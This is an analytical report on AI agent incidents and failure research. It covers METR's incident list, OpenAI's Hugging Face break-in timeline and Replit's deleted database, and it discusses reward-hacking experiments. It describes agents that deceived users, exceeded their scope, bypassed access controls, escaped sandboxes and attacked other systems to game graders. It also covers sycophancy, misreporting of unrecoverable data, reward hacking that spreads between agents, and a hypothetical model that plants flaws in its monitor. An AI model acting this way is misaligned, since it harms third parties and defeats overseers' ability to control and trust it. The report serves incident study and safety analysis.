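METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the most careful collection of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* accompanies its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, which it defines as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope (METR, 2026).

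Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch every case if companies applied it. That is reassuring about the agents of early 2026, but catching these cases still depends on someone keeping the monitoring running.

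The list can't show how common ordinary failures are, because METR included only deliberate acts by agents. It also can't be used to rank the companies. Twenty-one of the cases came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, perhaps because Anthropic disclosed more than other companies. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, in which METR found over 100 instances of cheating and kept the ones it considered most interesting.

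OpenAI began publishing individual cases in September. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to report safety problems. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

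In one June case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The separate model that graded the work did not consistently flag the behaviour. In a second case, an agent that needed to make a payment during a test used a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. Its reasoning was that the wallet's details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned".

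The same month, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported that the government did not hear about it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In October, Anthropic published its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, which Fortune also covered, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam.

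Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, according to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, such as attempts to escape a closed test environment or avoid a monitor. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 19 cases or METR's 44, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, and if 2% of 500,000 runs went wrong, there would be 10,000 episodes. Some of the reported episodes may be false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did.

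### How often a routine lapse was involved

The table applies two of the four questions, on intent and on barriers, to eight entries from these disclosures and press coverage of them. It separates lapses before the agent acted from those afterwards, since late reporting can't have caused the incident.

| Case | Did the AI system act against the operator's intent? | Lapse beforehand | Lapse afterwards |
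|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: hospital data, June | Yes | None mentioned | The grading model did not consistently flag it, and OpenAI disclosed it in October |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet, June | Yes | Somebody had left the wallet's details in public | OpenAI discovered it in September |
| OpenAI: agent changed an organisation's live systems while looking up public data, June | Yes | None mentioned | OpenAI disclosed it in October |
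| OpenAI: Medicare portal, June | Yes | None mentioned | The government heard about it in September |
| OpenAI: agents filled a dormant German wiki with messages | Yes | None mentioned | OpenAI knew for weeks before Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI: grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports, October | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic: false police tip, July | Yes | None mentioned | Anthropic took two months to detect and report it |
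| Anthropic: three tests with open internet access | Unclear | A contractor had wrongly left the access open | None mentioned |

Seven of the eight entries combine unwanted behaviour by an AI system with a routine lapse, but a clear lapse came first in only two. The best example is the contractor's mistake (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Intent is unclear in that case because a model with internet access may have no indication that somebody meant to block it.

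The count would be higher if live internet access itself counted as a lapse. OpenAI has since blocked it during training and evaluation, and Anthropic has suspended it for internal evaluations. But allowing it was a deliberate choice, and an agent that does online research needs some access. It looks more like a design with too little safety margin than an oversight.

Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. If Bengio is right, an ordinary fault in a grading program can help produce a misaligned agent. Someone who classifies the resulting incident as "misalignment" would then miss the grading fault that contributed to it.

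None of the accounts mentions an outside attacker starting the incident. Before the incidents, METR's examples of overreach already included circumventing safeguards and using resources that an agent was not meant to use, which describes the agents' behavior in the hospital and wallet cases well. But a list of things that agents might do wouldn't include the human part of the path, such as a contractor leaving a connection open.

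ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that agents could not complete as assigned. The companies may be right, but they have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a wrong setting is easier to correct than a model's tendency to get round obstacles. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited confidence in companies' ability to prevent all such behaviour.

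### What the counts miss

A database of news stories contains what journalists consider worth reporting. They are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a warehouse that orders too many boxes because nobody updated its forecasting model. The warehouse would probably log a stock error, if anything, and might not mention AI. Ordinary failures are therefore likely to be undercounted, though nobody knows by how much. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AI incident reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but public interest in AI rose too, so the increase may not mean that incidents became more common.

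The companies' disclosures probably err the other way, by overstating misalignment's share of failures. OpenAI's page lists cases of misalignment because OpenAI was looking for them. If it had searched as hard for expired passwords and unread alerts, it might have published a long list of those. Its search for misalignment was also incomplete. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found more sites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data.

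Public reports also often lack the information needed to identify a cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that these reports usually leave out the agent's written reasoning and its browser activity, which may be sensitive. In the wallet case, the agent had questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission. Without that reasoning, an investigator might have concluded that the agent believed the wallet was part of the test.

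Most of the harms in these records are small, so the records provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. A single disaster, whether deliberate or accidental, could cause more harm than all the recorded incidents combined.

### What companies have to report

Nuclear regulators deal with some of these problems by requiring reports before anyone is hurt. A US nuclear plant has 60 days to report a condition that could have stopped an important safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these reports in its precursor programme. It also has inspectors at every plant, so it doesn't rely only on what the owner notices.

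The EU's AI rules depend much more on harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Agents that fill a dormant wiki with messages don't clearly meet either test. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about the wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

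The EU's deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that discovers a June breach in September can still report it on time. If it never discovers the breach because it doesn't look, the deadline never starts. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, The Decoder reported that METR had called for independently led investigations of serious agent incidents.

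A rule like the nuclear one would require companies to report the contractor's open connection even if no model had used it, and Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters even if every contractor had behaved well. Regulators could then count safeguard lapses separately from agents' misbehaviour and see how often the two occur together.

Scoring those reports would be harder because AI has no single agreed endpoint, while nuclear analysts agree on what core damage is and have models of how a plant could reach it. METR comes closest to the nuclear approach by comparing each incident with what an agent would need to set up a "minimal rogue deployment", a copy of itself running outside its developer's control. But METR leaves ordinary mistakes off its list, just as the nuclear programme leaves out sabotage, so neither record can be used to measure how much one kind of failure contributes to the other.

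## Detailed investigations of AI failures

Counting incidents can't show how one fault leads to another, so investigators also have to reconstruct individual cases. One of the most closely studied is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The break-in resembles threat-model scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. But it began with tasks that the agents could not complete, and OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop it.

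### A timeline of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal library of software packages. The library could reach the internet, and many separate jobs logged in to it with the same credential, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave files for one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

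| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent received a task that depended on online files it couldn't open. Agents with similar problems left notes in the library, which became a message board | OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks |
| 26 May | Agents exploited a flaw in the library to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access |
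| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the library | A security alert led on-call staff to the message board. They advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the library crash | Responders discovered that someone had taken over the library. They rebuilt it and withdrew the shared credential from new jobs |
| 7–8 July | Agents found another way to the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
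| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16–17 July | Agents were by now targeting OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained full control of a group of research computers at OpenAI | An alert on 19 July led staff to stop the tests. They linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

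The task on 8 May contained links to online files, but OpenAI had blocked that agent from the internet. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running in June and July, had a similar problem. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

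(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may only have been very hard, but the effect on a persistent agent is similar, because it keeps looking for other routes when the intended one fails.

The repairs in early July dealt with the faults that responders knew about. Withdrawing the shared credential was sensible, but the agents built their second message board without needing to log in. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the first message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had come across it in May and June. The leaders treated the outage as a security problem in one piece of software, and the tests restarted once that software was working.

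OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident, while investigating a 19 July alert about activity inside OpenAI. This was about a week after the break-in, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, because its own investigators had found the address of OpenAI's library.

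OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used "should", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. Neither account explains why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. ExploitGym measures how well agents can hack, so signs of hacking may not have looked strange to them. If so, their advice was a reasonable but mistaken judgement about a single alert, and the fault lay in asking them to judge it when they didn't know what colleagues had seen a month earlier.

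### What outside investigators could check

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour separately (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but over 90% of those active on the board once the attack was under way did. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

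The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool an automated grader, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so the agents could have scored full marks without attacking anyone.

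The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew they were exceeding their task. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions, as Forlini notes, but Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told to use only the intended flaw in the software. Some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. This makes it hard to describe the break-in as an honest misunderstanding of their instructions.

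The investigators had good access in some respects but not in others:

- They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed the dates and questions with the company in advance.
- The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and the training that had produced the behaviour.
- They could not put questions to the experimental model.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important that they did not flag.
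- They had too much material to read, including about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it.

The last limit is awkward because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. The investigators caught their AI assistants making errors and could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, because the counts come fairly directly from OpenAI's stored data. The most important evidence about ordinary failures, such as who saw a warning and who decided to continue, comes only from OpenAI.

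### Three explanations of the break-in

The four questions used for earlier accidents give a mixed answer here:

1. **What started it?** Broken or unsolvable tasks and a shared piece of software, which are ordinary faults.
2. **Did any person or system act against the operator's intent?** The agents did, often knowingly. No person did.
3. **Which barrier was absent or had decayed?** The sandbox depended too much on one library. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. Warnings also failed to reach the people who decided to restart.
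4. **Had anyone named the path in advance?** People had named most of its parts. Developers' frameworks cover cyberattacks and loss of control, OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade, and ExploitGym's creators had warned about impossible tasks. The frameworks do not describe how an impossible task could lead agents to attack another company.

In its explanation, OpenAI gives most weight to the third question. It calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and lists fixes for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company has isolated its test computers more strictly, is training models to stop when a task is broken, and is writing clearer rules about who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is an improvement on June,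 when on-call staff could let a test continue without showing that it was safe.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what these agents had done, so it may not catch a different kind of attack as early. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June did not prevent the break-in two weeks later.

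The claim that the combination was rare is less convincing. OpenAI wants agents to be persistent, and it admits that small errors make it hard to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended. If one task in 1,000 were broken, a training run with a million tasks would contain 1,000 broken ones. Persistent agents and broken tasks, two of the conditions behind the break-in, would then be routine.

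In a commentary on OpenAI's report, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI sees the problem as mostly ordinary broken tasks and security gaps, when the deeper problem is that the models were willing to cheat. On this view, there will always be broken tasks and security gaps, so a model is safe only if it behaves well despite them. OpenAI's own evidence supports this explanation. When OpenAI reviewed the training behind the experimental model, it found that agents had cheated and probed its systems more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. After OpenAI rebuilt the library, agents regained access to the internet within about two days.

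In one OpenAI experiment, however, giving models the instructions and software that customers use reduced their tendency to attack OpenAI's systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Ordinary settings can therefore greatly change how a model behaves. But the same reduction in July would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

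Mowshowitz takes the ordinary failures seriously, and in the same commentary calls the decision not to report the message board to senior staff by far the most alarming failure. Mowshowitz disagrees with OpenAI about whether fixing such failures is enough.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the widespread description of the agents as "going rogue" because blaming their autonomy overlooks OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they worked. Singh explains that each group saw a different kind of problem. A researcher could see odd behaviour in one task, a security team a suspicious login, and an engineer a crash. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to review all such findings before a restart and to have the power to refuse it.

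The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made a similar complaint in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, calling OpenAI's first disclosure more a publicity announcement than an admission of fault. He also pointed out that hacking laws usually require someone to have hacked knowingly, which makes them hard to apply to a company that did not intend the attack.

Singh compares the restart to the Challenger disaster, where engineers gradually came to accept a warning sign. The comparison fits 27 June better than 7 July. The on-call staff in June knew about the message board and accepted it, but the leaders who handled the July outage had never heard of it. They were more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who never received the warning from Davis-Besse.

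Singh's explanation is strong on the first and third questions, which concern things OpenAI controlled, but it explains less about why the agents acted against their instructions. Singh's argument is compatible with Mowshowitz's, since a company can be fully responsible for an AI system that defied it. But the two arguments lead to different remedies, because giving a safety team control over restarts would not make a model less willing to cheat, and better training would not get a warning from one team to another.

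### A reversed sign

The other cases are smaller, and most involve no conflict between an AI system and its operator. They became known because a developer published an account or outsiders noticed, so they can't show how common such failures are.

The oldest case is a 2019 error in training GPT-2. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that engineers reorganising some code introduced a bug that reversed the reward, which taught the model to be as offensive as possible. OpenAI had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. A reversed reward alone would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the bug also reversed a penalty that normally keeps the model's language natural, and the combined effect was fluent text.

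People rated the model's output throughout training but had no way to stop the run while the researchers slept. OpenAI suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker halt the production line, and seven years later the company was again working out who could stop a run.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, had anticipated this kind of failure, considering what would happen if a stray cosmic ray reversed the sign of an advanced AI system's goals. Yudkowsky was worried about outcomes worse than human extinction and suggested that early systems should not contain a full description of human values, because reversing it would describe what people most want to avoid. This is a counterexample to the claim that people who imagine extreme disasters overlook ordinary faults, since Yudkowsky started from one of the most extreme disasters anyone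 has proposed and arrived at a one-character coding error. But the essay was about future AI systems, and nothing suggests that the people training GPT-2 used it to decide what to check.

### The ChatGPT update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

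OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Testing each change separately would have missed this combined effect, just as assessing each fault separately understated the danger at Davis-Besse.

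The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they couldn't point to a failed test. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests before release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Sycophancy was not among the risks tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had updated earlier that month.

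This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer gave an ordinary failure too little weight. OpenAI knew about both ordinary and adversarial risks, but it had built stronger checks against the adversarial ones. Those checks were not necessarily excessive, since a model that helps with a biological weapon could do far more damage than one that flatters people. The company has since said that it will treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a release.

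### Training that broke the developers' own rule

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. In 2025, OpenAI warned that penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading this reasoning during training.

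In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. A new automated check found that some training runs had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI tested the models and found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

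Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of the training environments for Claude Mythos Preview. The errors also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training environments at once and that nobody was directly responsible for checking them all.

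It also suggests a cheap remedy, which is to have someone read 100 random samples of what the reward calculation receives. If each sample had an 8% chance of containing the error, the chance that all 100 would miss it is

0.92^100 ≈ 0.00024

or about one in 4,200. Even 30 samples would have contained at least one example about 92% of the time. The reader would still have to know that the model's reasoning should not be there, so the check depends on a clear instruction as well as on the arithmetic.

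Both companies knew about this hazard, and OpenAI had published a warning about what would happen if developers graded a model's reasoning. But the failure happened when people who already agreed that they shouldn't do this did it by mistake. The hazard was also known in the case of the Los Alamos waste drum, but the written procedure was wrong.

The slip matters more after the events of July, because most of what investigators know about the Hugging Face agents' motives comes from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI now relies on monitoring such reasoning to catch the next attack. An accident that taught models to conceal their intentions would weaken that defence without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that either company's mistake had this effect, but an ordinary error of this kind could make an adversarial scenario harder to detect.

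### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

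The agent acted against its user's instruction, but its intent is hard to establish. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because it may only be a plausible phrase. It is much clearer that nothing stopped the agent from changing the live database while it was still developing the application, so the freeze was only a written request. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This separation would help whether the agent had misunderstood the freeze, ignored it or followed a hidden instruction from an attacker.

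A published security threat model had included this kind of ordinary failure two years earlier. In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, named "excessive agency" among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. One of its examples was a tool that only needs to read a database but also has permission to delete from it. OWASP's list covers damage from an AI system's errors as well as from attackers. The frontier safety frameworks did not cover this failure, and there was little reason to include it, since they address far greater harms than the loss of one company's records.

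### A packaging error at Anthropic

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a routine update to Claude Code, its coding agent, and accidentally included a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. The file is a common aid for finding bugs, and developers normally leave it out of a public release. It exposed about half a million lines of code, and people copied them widely before Anthropic could withdraw the update. Anthropic said human error in packaging the release caused the leak, nobody had broken in, and no customer data or credentials had leaked.

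Journalists reported at the time that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff had reviewed past releases for likely failures, they would have identified this one. An automatic check that blocks the publication of files that expose source code would have prevented it with little effort.

Developers' frontier frameworks mostly treat leaks as theft, chiefly of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves and that would let a thief run a copy. The leaked code did not include Claude's weights, so the damage was mainly commercial, although attackers could also study the code for flaws. A company with strict access controls on its weights can still publish something by mistake, because its release process exists to send files to the public. An analyst who asks only how a thief could get in would have no reason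 to examine the release process.

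## Experiments on how AI systems fail

Experimenters can give a model the same task dozens of times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way, whereas investigators usually have only one failure to study. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran such repeated trials in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They predicted that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, developers who prepare mainly for a scheming AI system are focusing on the less likely kind of failure.

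The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the paper. He argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume it would pursue one goal very consistently, but humans are intelligent and still often undermine themselves. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

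### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias. A scale that gives a different reading each time you step on it has variance. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors in the same way:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Error-incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and approaches 1 if its mistakes vary between attempts. In the coding tasks, each attempt passes or fails a test. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p).

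Suppose two models take the same ten tests many times, and both fail 20% of the time overall:

| Model | Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always passes the same eight tests and always fails the other two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| B | Passes every test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Model B's errors are easier to correct. If the tests were yes-or-no questions, asking each one three times and taking the majority answer would raise B's score to about 90% but leave A's at 80%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from one model did reduce its variance. They point out that an agent often can't do this, because it can't undo real-world actions.

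### What the experiment found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They collected at least 30 attempts at each.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty alone could have explained this, because models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. This comparison is better evidence, but it doesn't settle the cause. A long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one, and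 that may be due to the question rather than the model.

On easy general knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, they learned the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

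### From inconsistent errors to industrial accidents

The main published critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, but it could still be pursuing a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better situation, because the bad behaviour would be less likely to stay consistent across time and copies of the model. He added that a deceptive schemer's behaviour would show up as bias, since it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome.

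That is true only if the tests include the situation in which the model schemes, and even then averaging across tasks can hide the scheming. Suppose a model does 1,000 kinds of task. On 999 of them, it makes a random error 1% of the time. On the remaining one, maintaining the software that monitors it, it always plants the same flaw. By the formula for pass-or-fail tests, about 90% of its error is variance. An engineer who looked only at that share would think the model just makes random mistakes, and would miss the sabotage.

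Another problem with the comparison to industrial accidents is that many of them came from consistent errors. Los Alamos packed several hundred waste drums with the same unsuitable litter, and JCO's own procedure told workers to use steel buckets. The reversed reward made GPT-2 reliably offensive. All of these would count mostly as bias. A commenter on the critique noted that variance can also be deliberate, since the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably. The split between bias and variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a failure is ordinary or adversarial.

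Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can't measure a hidden goal in open-ended work. They also warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, consistent errors could become the main kind as the model gets more capable. In the comments on the critique, one co-author agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but called parts of the blog post sloppy and revised the post.

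### Checking the measure, and newer models

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the error-incoherence measure. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, because none of its error counts as bias, while a model that picks the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Similarly, in the pass-or-fail version, if a model improves from passing 80% of the time to 95%, its error-incoherence rises from 80% to 95%, even though its results vary less.

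A better model can therefore have higher error-incoherence only because it is right more often. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the paper's raw data with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard questions. It weakens the finding about long reasoning less, because models are less accurate on questions that make them reason longer. The flaw should therefore have lowered their error-incoherence on those questions, but it rose.

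The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the leading models of 2026. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, 175 short questions 20 times each. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions got compatible answers all 20 times. But the questions were chosen to be clear, and most of the models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 agent runs with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks they approached consistently, but only 41% to 65% on tasks they approached in many different ways. Inconsistency was still a sign of error in these models, but the experiment didn't test whether inconsistency grows with task length.

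### When agents can see each other's work

Hägele's team measured models that worked alone, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared a message board, and hundreds of them kept up one attack for days. Even if each agent was erratic, the attack is hard to call a "hot mess". The agents were looking for ways to fool a grader, so the attack fits the paper's warning about reward hacking better than its image of a distracted plant operator.

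Sharing can make errors consistent across agents. While agents are isolated, a trick that one in a thousand finds is a random event, but once that agent posts it, all the others can use it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how false mathematical proofs spread through a library that automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in the OpenAI case, the agents who found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. We can't tell from an incident like that how much the sharing contributed.

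Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. He wrote down the design and his predictions before each experiment. Agents received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

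When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and the system automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If cheating counted as the error and every agent in a group had the same chance of cheating on every problem, error-incoherence would be 93% for the lone agents and 6% for those who had seen an accepted cheat. The same model's errors would go from almost entirely scattered to almost entirely consistent, and a developer who tested it only in isolation would have no warning of the change.

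Some of the change came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the tests. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. In a later experiment that included the sentence, one example of an accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%, which is a fairer measure of the example's effect.

The 94% also comes from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for about four-fifths of all the agents. Other OpenAI models reacted in the same direction, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so it is too early to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

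Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater in the record and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in a separate experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

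Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because certain problems are easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat.

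### How far this resembles drift

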